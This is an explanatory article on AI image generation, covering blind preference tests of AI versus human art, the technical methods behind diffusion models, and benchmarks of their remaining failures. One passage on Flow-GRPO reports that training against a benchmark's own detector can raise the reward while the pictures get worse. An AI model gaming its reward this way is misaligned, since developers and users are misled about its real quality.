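Alexander also asked participants for their favorite picture. The two most popular were AI images, as were six of the top ten. The preference for AI images was much smaller across all the responses. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalyzed them in *Beauty Is Human* and found that AI images made up 55.6% of people's favorites and 52.2% of the other pictures they judged. Some of that lead may come from the mix of styles, since the most popular AI images were mostly Impressionist. Without the Impressionist pictures,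 human works would have taken the top two places.

When people who said they loathed AI art couldn't see who had made each picture, 47% chose an AI image as their favorite, compared with the 52% expected from random picks. Alexander reported that many of them preferred AI art, and the group's two most popular pictures were AI images. But it is more accurate to say that they chose AI art almost as often as chance would predict, which is still hard to reconcile with finding all of it ugly.

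People rate the same picture lower when they think an AI made it. In the experiments that Chen and colleagues review, researchers showed people identical paintings with different labels. Participants liked a painting less, and found it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when it was labelled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell the human and AI works apart. The drop in perceived creativity was larger among people who believed only humans can be creative. In another experiment, people rated an image without knowing its source, then rated it lower once they learned it came from an AI.

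One experiment measured the effect of labels using five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers who knew nothing about who wrote the poems gave the AI poems an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18. The researchers told a second group that a named poet had written each of the ten poems, and told a third group that an AI program had. The second group's ratings were 0.81 points higher than the third's, a difference almost three quarters as large as the AI poems' 1.12-point advantage in the blind test. Some of that difference may come from the prestige of the poets' names, however, and the effect could be different for pictures.

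Most pictures online have no reliable label, so people guess whether a human or an AI made them. In Alexander's test, participants thought a human had made their favorite picture 77% of the time, while other people thought so of the same pictures only 55% of the time. The gap appeared for all fifty pictures and was about the same whether a human or an AI had made the favorite. Among participants who loathed AI art and had picked an AI picture as their favorite, 80% believed a human had made it.

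There are two main explanations for this. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. The gap was widest among people who loathed AI art, at 25 percentage points, which favors the first explanation. But it was still 17 points among those who rated AI art most highly, which the first explanation can't easily account for. Both effects probably contribute. *Distinguishing Human From Machine* (Razak, 2026) found something similar among 33 high-school art students, who rated pictures as less creative when they believed AI had made them, even if a person had.

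### Is a better-liked picture better art?

Rising arena ratings show that people like AI images more than they used to, but they don't necessarily show that the art is better. Voters respond partly to technical finish, such as natural light, believable hands and clean composition. People usually take artistic merit to include more than finish, such as an original idea, an intention behind the choices, a distinctive style and some variety from one work to the next. AI images can improve greatly in finish without gaining any of these other qualities.

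The most detailed criticism of the pictures in Alexander's test came from a friend of his, a digital artist who uses the name Ilzo. Alexander especially liked *Ancient Gate*, an AI picture of a ruined gateway, but Ilzo objected that it was full of detail and "all the details are bad and incoherent". She said the ornaments didn't resemble anything, even a worn-down version of something, and that only the left column had a kind of door, for no apparent reason. Human artists, she said, leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be.

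This complaint is about intention: the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, and nobody decides why the door is there. The scores partly support Ilzo, since professional artists did better than other participants, and those who hated AI art did better still. Her example is weaker evidence of a trained eye, because about nine in ten people who hadn't chosen *Ancient Gate* as their favorite also recognized it as AI.

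One reply is that AI pictures contain human choices, since the hobbyists in Alexander's test decided what to ask for and which results to submit. Alexander also rejected the idea that AI can't invent a style, pointing to a strange bird in the test unlike any he had seen from a human artist. That is only one picture and one viewer's memory, but it counts against the claim that AI can't be original.

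Sameness is harder to capture with preference ratings. Developers commonly adjust their models using people's ratings of quality and beauty, as Roca and colleagues note, and the results often look like over-refined studio photographs. Each picture may deserve its votes, but a thousand of them look alike. Ilzo compared the effect to friends who keep inviting you to dinner and serving the same cheap, oversweetened protein shake. People choosing between two images can't judge this repetition because they don't see the rest of the set.

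Alexander's test can't settle this complaint either, because he left out most images in the house style. He conceded that people who hate AI art may just be tired of seeing so much of it. But the sameness comes at least partly from default settings. Roca and colleagues got the Flux model to produce pictures resembling amateur snapshots by asking for that style. They attribute the usual look to developers' choices and training data, not to a limit on what the models can do.

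Other critics reject the blind test itself. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, agrees with the writer Max Read that the quiz measured reactions to "a series of jpegs, stripped of all context", not to art. On this view, the experience of standing in front of a painting is part of the work, and a small image on a screen leaves it out. Someone who thinks this way could also defend the lower ratings for pictures with an AI label. If people value art partly for the maker's effort and experience, they have a good reason to value a picture less when they learn it had no such maker.

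Alexander answers that many people call AI art hideous, which is a claim about how it looks. A blind test is a fair way to check that claim, and the results count strongly against it, at least for carefully chosen pictures. They count much less against someone who cares who made a work and why. Alexander himself brought up Marcel Duchamp, who submitted a urinal to an art exhibition. In 2004, art professionals voted it the most influential artwork of the twentieth century, though it would probably win few votes in a preference arena.

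Judgments of quality can also change with time. In *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, the economist Scott Sumner recalls that Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers deceived the art experts of his day. Sumner calls himself a mediocre critic but says he can now easily see the difference, and that the forgery he discusses looks worse than even one of Vermeer's weakest paintings.

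## What made image generators better?

Researchers published most of the methods behind today's image generators between 2020 and 2024, often with experiments showing how much each one helped. The newest leading models are harder to explain, because their developers disclose little except that a language model now helps plan the picture. But in 2026 a modest budget was enough to train a good open model, which suggests published methods and well-chosen data account for much of the progress.

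### Predicting the noise

GANs could make sharp pictures by 2020, but they were hard to train. Diffusion models had existed since 2015, but nobody had shown that they could produce high-quality pictures. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that they could, using a simple training objective.

Each training example starts with a real picture, x₀, and a grid of random static of the same size, ε. The training program picks a noise level t between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes the two:

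xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

The number ᾱₜ sets the balance. It is close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the picture is almost clean, and close to 0 at the highest, where almost nothing but static remains. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and has to predict the static. Training reduces the loss, which is the average squared error of that prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

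Here ε̂ is the network's prediction, and E means the average over pictures, static and noise levels.

For a pixel with the value 0.5, if the static is −1 and ᾱₜ is 0.64, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If the network predicts −0.9 for the static, its squared error is 0.01. Subtracting 0.6 × (−0.9) from the noisy pixel and dividing by 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.425 for the original pixel, so a network that can predict the static can also estimate the picture.

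Early in generation, this estimate is blurry because an image with so much noise could have come from many different pictures. So the program removes the noise a little at a time, and each step narrows down what the picture could be.

Ho and colleagues derived their loss by simplifying a stricter mathematical objective, dropping the extra weight it gave to almost clean pictures. This shifted training toward noisier, harder cases. On a standard collection of tiny photographs, the strict objective gave an FID of 13.51 and the simplified one 3.17 (lower is better). The best comparable GAN in their table scored 3.26. Diffusion had caught up with GANs in quality, but it was slow because each picture took 1,000 passes through the network.

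### Working on a compressed picture

The next problem was computing time. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that training the strongest diffusion models took 150 to 1,000 days of work by a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. Generating 50,000 pictures took one GPU about five days.

Most of the data in a digital picture describes details that people barely notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate program, called an autoencoder, to compress pictures and restore them. The diffusion model works only on the compressed version, called the latent. After the diffusion model has finished removing the noise, the autoencoder turns the latent into a full picture in a single pass.

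A 512 by 512 pixel picture with three color values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers at each position, so the latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, one forty-eighth as many. The smaller latent reduces the diffusion network's computation at every step, while the autoencoder has to restore the full-size picture only once.

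Rombach and colleagues compared several levels of compression, training each model on the same hardware for the same number of steps. The model that shrank each side by a factor of 8 ended with an FID 38 points lower than the model that worked directly on pixels. A factor of 32 was too much, because the autoencoder discarded information needed to reconstruct the image accurately. In another test, which involved filling in missing parts of photographs, working on latents was at least 2.7 times as fast as working on pixels and also improved the FID.

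The autoencoder can lose fine detail, but the method made high-resolution diffusion practical for people without a data center. Stable Diffusion used it, which helps explain why that model could run on a home computer.

### Trading variety for accuracy

A diffusion model that simply receives the prompt as an extra input often follows it only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the prompt's influence after training. During training, the program deletes the description from a random 10% or 20% of the examples, so the same network learns to predict noise both with and without one. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

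guided prediction = (1 + w) ε̂(xₜ, c) − w ε̂(xₜ)

In the formula, c is the prompt and w is the strength of the guidance. The guided prediction is the prediction with the prompt, plus w times the difference between the predictions with and without it. If the network predicts 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, and w is 3, the guided prediction is 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1.

Ho and Salimans tested this on a model that generated 128-by-128-pixel images of objects from a fixed list of categories. They measured FID, which gets worse when images are too similar, and the Inception score, which rises when a classifier can confidently name what each image shows.

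| Guidance strength (w) | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made objects easier to recognize, but it also made the pictures less varied and their colors often too strong. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates the cause with a two-dimensional example in which guidance removes outliers but crowds the remaining samples into the middle of the distribution.

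Guidance greatly improved text-to-image models, cutting the FID of Rombach and colleagues' model from 23.31 to 12.63, about the same as that of a model four times its size. It also doubled the computation, because the network runs twice at each step. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety from guidance could do harm where the training data contain few examples of something. That loss probably also contributes to the sameness that critics of AI art complain about.

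Google's Imagen needed strong guidance to follow its prompts, but this guidance also made its pictures look unnatural. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* traces the problem to pixel values outside the range of real pictures, an error that grew from step to step. Google's researchers fixed it by scaling the values back into range at every step, which let them use more guidance without ruining the colors.

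### Better text encoders and better captions

A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the image network can use. Developers had usually trained their encoders on captioned pictures. Google's Imagen instead used T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text, without training it further. Google's researchers found that enlarging the text encoder improved the images' realism and how well they matched the prompt much more than enlarging the image network did.

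Imagen reached an FID of 7.27 (lower is better) on a standard collection of captioned photographs, compared with 10.39 for DALL-E 2. Asked which looked more real, people picked Imagen's picture over the actual photograph 39.5% of the time. T5-XXL did no better than CLIP's text encoder on the simple captions in that collection, but on 200 harder prompts, people preferred the pictures made with T5-XXL for both their quality and how well they matched the prompt.

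A more recent experiment points to the same conclusion. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), the paper on an open-weights model of that name, compares three partly trained models that differed almost only in their text encoders. As the encoder grew from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters, the GenEval score rose from 0.60 to 0.65. But a large encoder may also be wasteful. *Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that T5-XXL was trained on general web text, and that image prompts resemble only a small part of that text. The paper therefore trains a smaller encoder to steer the image model in the same way as the large one.

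No encoder could make up for bad captions in the training data. Web captions rarely mention where things are, how many there are or what color they are, and a model can't learn what "left of" means from captions that leave out position. Some captions have nothing to do with the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al.) gives the example of a photograph of a bathtub captioned with an advertisement for a plumbing website.

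Betker and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained a program to write captions, tuned it on long descriptions that covered the background, colors, style and any visible text, and used it to recaption their whole image collection. They then trained otherwise identical image models on different captions and compared their CLIPScores, which measure how well an image matches a text. The models trained mostly on machine-written captions scored slightly higher when the test used human captions, and much higher when it used detailed descriptions. Of the mixtures they tried, 95% machine-written captions worked best and 65% worst. They kept some human captions to stop the image model from copying patterns in the program's captions, such as always starting with "a".

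DALL-E 3 used the 95% mixture. On the hard prompts from the Imagen paper, an automatic judge rated 70% of its pictures correct, compared with 49% for DALL-E 2. Betker and colleagues caution that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so the captions account for only part of the gain.

Training on long captions made the model work best with long prompts, but most people type short ones. OpenAI therefore had its language model, GPT-4, expand the prompt first. If someone asked for a bird scaring a scarecrow, GPT-4 would describe the bird's wingspan, the sunlit field and the scarecrow's tattered clothes.

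### Transformers and straight paths

Early diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture in stages and then enlarges it again. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replaced it with a transformer, the design behind large language models. A transformer divides the latent into small patches and lets every patch use information from every other patch and from the words of the prompt. This makes it easier to relate distant parts of a picture to each other. Developers also already knew from language models that transformers improve reliably as they grow.

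Li, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, compared models with 0.4 billion to 4 billion parameters. Adding transformer layers to a U-Net improved prompt adherence more per parameter than widening the network. They also found a U-Net that was 45% smaller and 28% faster than Stable Diffusion XL's, so the older design still had room for improvement.

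Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also changed the training objective to one called rectified flow. It mixes the picture and the static along a straight line, where t now runs from 0 for the clean picture to 1 for pure static:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

The network predicts the direction from the picture to the static, which is ε − x₀, and the loss is again the average squared error:

L = E ‖(ε − x₀) − v̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

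For a pixel of 0.5 and static of −1, the direction is −1.5 at every point on the line. Generation starts at −1 and moves the opposite way, and −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, the original pixel. A network that predicted the direction exactly could produce the picture in one step. In practice, the same static is compatible with many pictures, so the first prediction points towards an average of them and the path bends as the picture takes shape. But a path that bends only a little needs fewer steps than one that bends a lot. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps in 2020, Rombach and colleagues used 250 in their text-to-image test, and tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 2026 used 40. Some of that reduction came from better ways of choosing the steps, which also work with older models.

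FLUX.1 dev scored 0.66 on GenEval, compared with 0.50 for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new design because the two models also differ in size, data and text encoder. FLUX.1 dev still got only 22% of the prompts about position right.

### Tuning on preferences and rewards

A model trained on pictures from the web learns to imitate them, including the ugly ones, so developers add a tuning stage. In preference tuning, people pick the better image from each pair, a second program learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the image model more likely to produce pictures that this program scores highly. Reinforcement learning can also base the reward on something a computer can check directly, such as whether an object detector finds the right objects. The model generates several images for the same prompt, and training makes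 those with above-average scores more likely.

A method called Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. That gain may overstate the improvement in the pictures, because the model was trained with GenEval's own detector as the reward. Several studies have found that pictures can get worse while the reward goes up.

Another, much simpler way to get correct pictures more often is to draw several and keep the best. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, November 2026) compared this with tuning the model on 398 new prompts, with people checking the results. When an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it, a single image from the tuned model was correct for 68% of the prompts, compared with 41% for the original model.

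Reinforcement learning helped more with prompts that specified where objects should be, such as one object to the left of another. For these prompts, about a fifth of the total, a single image from the tuned model was correct 92% of the time, while a person looking through eight of the original model's images found a correct one only 52% of the time. For the other prompts, a person looking through three of the original model's images found a correct one 76% of the time, which matched the tuned model's success rate with a single image.

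Users don't want to check sixteen pictures by hand. When another AI model chose the best of sixteen, people found its choice correct for 70.4% of prompts, compared with 75.9% for one image from the tuned model. A repeat of the test found a similar gap. An automatic detector similar to the one used as the reward measured a gap twice as large, while an automatic judge similar to the AI model that chose the images measured none. Researchers who rely on one automatic judge could therefore reach either conclusion.

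Reinforcement learning made the original model's occasional successes common, and it also produced new ones. Given up to 128 tries, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the original model did not. The original model solved 10 of those with 1,024 tries, but most of the other 10, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, combined a position with unusual colors. Bhatnagar also had one model start a picture and the other finish it, on 33 prompts where tuning had helped a lot. When the tuned model drew only the first 8 of the 40 steps, 89% of its advantage remained. Those early steps settle the layout, which would explain why tuning helped most on prompts about position.

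The choice also affects computing time. On a fast GPU, the tuned model took 1.75 seconds to draw one image, while drawing sixteen and choosing the best took 28.7 seconds. Tuning took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so it saves computing time only after about 267,000 prompts, a small number for a popular service. Tuning also reduced variety. A set of 32 images for one prompt contained the equivalent of 3.1 clearly different pictures, down from 4.3.

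### From dozens of steps to a few

Distillation makes a model faster by training a copy, the student, to produce in one step what the original, the teacher, produces in several. In one version, each student learns to do two of the teacher's steps at once and then becomes the teacher for the next student. Five rounds would reduce 128 steps to 4. Developers often add a discriminator, as in a GAN, because images made in so few steps otherwise tend to be blurry.

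A student can also learn to produce the guided result in one pass per step instead of two. A model that uses 50 steps with guidance runs its network 100 times per picture, while a student that uses 4 steps without guidance runs it 4 times, about one twenty-fifth of the work. Two of the cheapest models in the earlier price comparison, FLUX.1 schnell and Z-Image Turbo, are distilled.

Distillation can speed up a model with little loss of quality. Boogu-Image-0.1 comes in a full version, Base, and a fast one, Turbo. According to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, Base can cost 50 to 100 times as much as Turbo, although their pictures are often nearly indistinguishable. On a recent test with English prompts, Turbo scored slightly higher, at 51.6 to Base's 51.0. It did worse on pages full of small text, where it left visible flaws. In a review of earlier work, Bhatnagar notes that some distilled models also lose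 their advantage when a user can choose from many images.

### Drawing with a language model

The first step in joining image generators to language models was to connect two separate models. In October 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) announced that the company was adding DALL-E 3 to ChatGPT as its image component. The language model could write a detailed prompt, and DALL-E 3 drew the picture.

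In March 2025, OpenAI gave GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the ability to make images itself. OpenAI described the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece, like the first DALL-E, instead of using diffusion. Because the same model handles text and images, it can use the earlier conversation, uploaded pictures and its general knowledge to make an image. The new generator was a large advance in the ratings, but OpenAI did not publish the model's size, its training data or an experiment showing how much the integration helped.

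Google's Nano Banana Pro, from late 2025, added planning and search. It uses the reasoning of Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro and generates up to two intermediate images to improve the composition before the final one, according to *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. It can also look up facts with Google Search, which is useful for maps and diagrams. In Google's own tests of infographics, it was rated 106 points above the company's previous image model, which means it should win about 65% of comparisons between the two. Google did not disclose the model's size, design details or training methods.

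Outsiders fill such gaps with guesses. *A New Top Banana*, a post by Toback on a Duke University blog, describes in detail how OpenAI's GPT Image 2 works. According to the post, the model maps where each object should go, calculates the distances between objects and checks the spelling before it draws anything. OpenAI has said that the model reasons before drawing, but the post doesn't show how Toback could know the rest. It also claims that Google's Nano Banana models start predicting pixels immediately, which conflicts with the account of Nano Banana Pro's intermediate images. The post is more useful as a user's report, in which Toback doubts the 99% text accuracy that others had reported and notes that one of the model's pictures contained a building that does not exist.

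*Boogu-Image-0.1* reports that GPT Image 2 can take up to 100 times as long as Z-Image Turbo for a prompt as simple as "a beautiful girl". Hidden planning and checking could explain the delay, but so could a larger network, more drawing steps or safety filters.

Open models provide better evidence that planning helps, because researchers can switch it on and off. Boogu-Image-0.1's Base version scored 53.7 on the same test as before when a language model first reasoned about each prompt and rewrote it, and 51.0 without that step. EPIC's results on GenEval 2 also suggest that planning helps. The leading companies probably gain something from similar methods, but nobody outside them can say how much.

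### Data, computing power and published methods

The Boogu-Image-0.1 developers trained their base model from scratch for about $400,000. When its prompts were rewritten first, the model scored 53.7 on a test, close to the 54.2 scored by GPT Image 1, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. The training data contained 209 million different pictures, fewer than the 250 million OpenAI had used for the first DALL-E. Boogu is much better than DALL-E, and most of the improvement must come from better methods, better-chosen data and the use of other developers' models, because more data and more spending can't explain it.

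The developers call the $400,000 a theoretical cost, and it doesn't cover everything the model depended on. Boogu-Image-0.1 uses a text encoder that Alibaba had already trained, and other companies' models helped write its captions, so others had paid for much of the computing power. Those models did not exist in 2021, so a team starting then could not have bought the same result for $400,000.

Tuning can be far cheaper than the main training. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Flow-GRPO's 2,000 GPU-hours would cost about $4,000, or 1% of Boogu's budget. A newer method reached the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on a faster GPU. These figures cover only the successful run, not failed experiments or researchers' salaries.

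The choice of data also matters. Li and colleagues trained on up to 600 million pictures and found that the quality and variety of the collection mattered more than its size. The Boogu developers started with 187 million pictures from public collections and added 22 million chosen to cover specific skills. With these, the model's score rose from 48.5 to 53.7, and its accuracy in writing English text rose from 83% to 95%.

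The first of those gains may be overstated. The model scores 53.7 when a language model rewrites its prompts, and 51.0 without rewriting. If the model trained on public data alone was scored without rewriting, about half of the improvement came from rewriting. The gain in text accuracy doesn't have this problem.

For a skill like drawing Chinese characters, the right training examples were more useful than a larger general collection. In one experiment, the model could hardly draw a character that was missing from its training data, but drew characters reliably once they had appeared about 300 times. The developers then made sure that the 3,500 most common characters appeared at least that often, and the model's score for Chinese text rose from 0.906 to 0.954.

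Computing power still matters, since larger encoders and larger image networks both help, and several strong open models were trained on billions of pictures. Computing power may matter most for the best models. GPT Image 2 scored 65.2 on the test where Boogu-Image-0.1 scored 53.7, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much of that lead comes from more computing power, better private data or secret methods.

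## What do the best image generators still get wrong?

The best image generators still fail most prompts that depend on exact numbers, hidden calculations or the laws of physics. On the hardest recent test, the top-scoring generator got only 24% of its pictures completely right. Another generator's score more than doubled when a language model rewrote its prompts, which shows that much of the problem is working out what to draw. Scores on hard tests are still rising from one release to the next, but much faster for some abilities than others.

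### A test built from failures

*GenOlympiad* is a set of 801 prompts that the leading image generators tend to get wrong. Researchers at ANU and the design company Canva published it in October 2026 because older tests, such as GenEval, had become too easy for those models. One prompt describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. Image generators can draw convincing light and textures, but they usually point the needle somewhere else. Other prompts call for twelve rhyming lines that all end in "-ation", a molecule drawn from its chemical code, or a comic whose character wears the same rings in every panel.

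Another prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131. If every die showed a six, the total would be 138, so the dice have to add up to seven less than that, for example with sixteen sixes and seven fives. The prompt gives only the total, so the model has to find a combination that fits.

Scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice and whether their top faces are visible. If any answer is no, the picture scores zero. Otherwise the scoring program draws a box around each die, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can read images, checks that the boxes are in the right places. If they aren't, the program tries again. It then records the number on each die, and a short script counts the dice and adds up the numbers. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement, so a picture of 23 dice that total 130 fails. A relaxed score gives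 partial credit.

To check this method, the researchers had 41 people answer 365 of the same questions, with three people on each. The automatic answers matched the majority 95.3% of the time. On 117 hard questions that needed boxes and lines drawn on the picture, agreement was 91.5% with the drawings and 68.4% when the AI judge only looked at the picture.

If the boxes are still wrong after several tries, the task doesn't count toward the model's score. This happens more often with weaker models, so their scores may leave out some of their worst pictures.

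Google's Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of any image generator, at 23.9. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro scored 15.1 and GPT Image 2.5 scored 14.9. That is practically a tie, since GPT Image 2.5's own score changed by more than that gap in a second run, to 14.2. GPT Image 1, from 2025, scored 5.2, and no open-weight model scored above 3.5.

### Working out the answer and drawing it

The researchers also gave the prompts to two language models that drew each picture by writing code for a web page. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.5, both far above any image generator. Code suits these prompts because a program can check that 23 numbers add up to 131 and then draw one die for each number. But the pictures were plainer, and an AI judge gave GPT-6 Astra's 4.61 out of 10 for looks, compared with 5.51 for GPT Image 2.5's. Seedream 5.0 Pro's pictures scored about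 the same as GPT-6 Astra's, at 4.62.

In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before GPT Image 2.5 drew the picture. The strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 with no change to the image model. The table compares GPT Image 2.5's results with those GPT-5.6 Sol got by drawing the pictures itself.

| Ability | GPT Image 2.5 | GPT Image 2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol drawing with code |
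|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calculations | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Instructions that defy common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Consistency across the picture | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physics | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| World knowledge | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Symbols and notation | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
| Space and 3D | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
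| All prompts | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

The same language model does the reasoning in the last two columns, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the drawing. The two columns are almost the same for hidden calculations and text, so GPT Image 2.5 could apparently draw the numbers or words about as reliably as code could once a rewritten prompt supplied them.

Prompts about three-dimensional space were an exception, with the score falling from 18.4 to 12.5 after rewriting. Some of that drop may be chance, since the second run without rewriting scored 16.5. Code also did better with symbols and exact quantities, where a small error in position or shape can ruin the picture. Its lead on world knowledge may be due to the coding models' ability to search the web.

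Rewriting the prompts closed about four fifths of the overall performance gap between GPT Image 2.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol drawing with code. This suggests that the image generator's main weakness on these prompts is working out what the picture should contain, and that imprecise geometry is a smaller problem but harder to fix. Better reasoning is also needed, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed most of the prompts even when it drew with code.

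The gain is surprisingly large, because the researchers had tried to leave out prompts that a language model could easily simplify. The choice of rewriter also matters. PromptEnhancer-32B, a program built to rewrite prompts, raised the score only to 15.1. OpenAI's Images 2.0 already does some research and planning before it draws, according to The Next Web, so its users may get part of this benefit.

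Zhao, Song and Wang (2026), in *GenPuzzle*, found a similar contrast between answers and geometry. They gave three image generators pictures of 2,005 puzzles and asked each to draw the solution without changing anything else. Seedream 5.0 Pro did best, averaging 40.6 out of 100, though it scored 96 on four-by-four Sudoku grids, where the solution is a set of digits. The generators did especially badly on mazes and matchstick puzzles, which require a precise change that leaves everything else in place. Zhao and colleagues point out that a wrong picture doesn't always mean wrong reasoning, because a model may solve a puzzle correctly but draw the solution badly.

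### Exams, diagrams and design work

The leading models do much better on exam questions. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 exam-style prompts in ten subjects, each requiring a drawing. GPT-5 marks each picture on about seven points, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. It also checks spelling, readability and logical consistency. A picture that misses any of the points fails.

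GPT Image 1 got 13.1% of these pictures right, GPT Image 1.5 got 42.5% and Nano Banana Pro got 70.2%. GPT Image 2 has since reached 74.6%, according to *GenOlympiad*. Results vary by subject. For example, Nano Banana Pro got 98% of the history drawings right but only 56% of the mathematical ones. The best open model, FLUX.2 dev, got 2.4% right overall.

*MathGen* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on mathematics. Its scripts detect lines, shapes and text in each picture and check them against the problem. On 350 plain diagrams, Nano Banana Pro scored 53.7%, up from 22.9% for the original Nano Banana. Scores rose in most domains, with the largest gain in graphs of functions, from 10% to 70%. GPT Image 1.5 scored 39.1%, up from 30.9% for GPT Image 1, but both scored 20% on diagrams of sets.

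Most of the stronger models did worse on the same mathematics when it was set in a realistic scene. GPT Image 1.5 got 38.6% of 70 problems right as plain diagrams, but only 18.6% when the same numbers and relations had to appear in a realistic scene. Part of that drop may come from the scripts that check the images, since shapes are harder to detect against a busy background, although Liu and colleagues worded the prompts to keep the important parts visible.

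Image generators also fall short in professional design work. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts written with artists and designers. An AI judge, trained on ratings by 80 art-school graduates, gave each relevant detail 0 for a clear defect, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellence. GPT Image 2 came first with only 64.7 overall, though it scored above 90 for graphic design.

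But no model scored above 20.9 for anatomy. Since a pass is worth 60, at most 35% of the relevant pictures can have passed. The best score for physical logic was 31.9, so at most 53% passed. These rates depend on how strict the judge is. The judge ranks models in nearly the same order as human experts do, but that is weaker evidence that it is as strict as they are.

Image generators also often make physical mistakes when a picture has to show something happening. Wu and Huang (2026), in *Can Image Models Imagine Time?*, had models draw four panels of a single action, such as opening a drawer and taking something out. Recurring errors included characters changing appearance, duplicated objects and results that appeared before their causes.

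### Why ordinary prompts go better

GenOlympiad uses prompts chosen because image generators did badly on them, so a low score doesn't mean that most pictures people request come out wrong. The researchers started with about 1,600 task ideas from Claude Opus 5, based on examples that people had written, and tried the resulting prompts on five image generators. They removed any prompt on which three or more models got full marks. They kept each remaining prompt only if its average score was below 35 out of 100, or below 60 if at least one model scored zero.

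They also listed prompts that were too easy to include. One was for eight objects arranged in specific ways, such as an orange bottle behind a blue book and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. GPT Image 2 drew it correctly. In 2022, DALL-E 2 could not correctly arrange a sphere, a cube and a pyramid.

GenOlympiad's prompts are also unusually long, averaging 199 words. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its range of scenes on what people actually request, and its English prompts for general images average 31 words. A one-sentence request for a dog on a beach leaves most details open, so there is much less to get wrong.

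The selection also affects comparisons between models. The five generators used to choose the prompts included GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, whose scores may be lower as a result, but not Nano Banana Pro or GPT Image 2.5. This may explain part of GPT Image 2.5's lead over GPT Image 2, 14.9 to 10.2.

### Is progress slowing?

Progress on hard prompts has not clearly slowed. When OpenAI released GPT Image 2 in April 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the advance over GPT Image 1 to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-5, as Willison reported in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* (2026). The measured size of that advance varies widely between hard tests.

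| Test | GPT Image 1 | GPT Image 1.5 | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenExam | 13.1 | 42.5 | 74.6 | |
| MathGen | 30.9 | 39.1 | | |
| Qwen-Image-Bench | 54.1 | 59.7 | 64.7 | |
| GenOlympiad | 5.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |

From GPT Image 1 to GPT Image 2, the score rose almost sixfold on GenExam and doubled on GenOlympiad, but increased by only a fifth on Qwen-Image-Bench. Most of these tests give credit only for fully correct pictures, while Qwen-Image-Bench averages grades for many details, including basic ones that older models already handled.

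Scores can stop rising because a test has become too easy. This happened to GenEval, and it has nearly happened to the history questions in GenExam, where Nano Banana Pro's 98% leaves almost no room for a higher score.

Models can also keep improving in ways that most users don't notice. Li and colleagues found that the 18 models in Qwen-Image-Bench differed little in basic image quality but much more in creative work. OpenAI's recent announcements also emphasize refinements, promoting Images 2.5 for more natural lighting, richer textures and more reliable editing, and Images 2.6 mainly for speed, editing and short animations. Still, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (September 2026) reports that each generation shows dramatic improvement, although some signs of AI remain.

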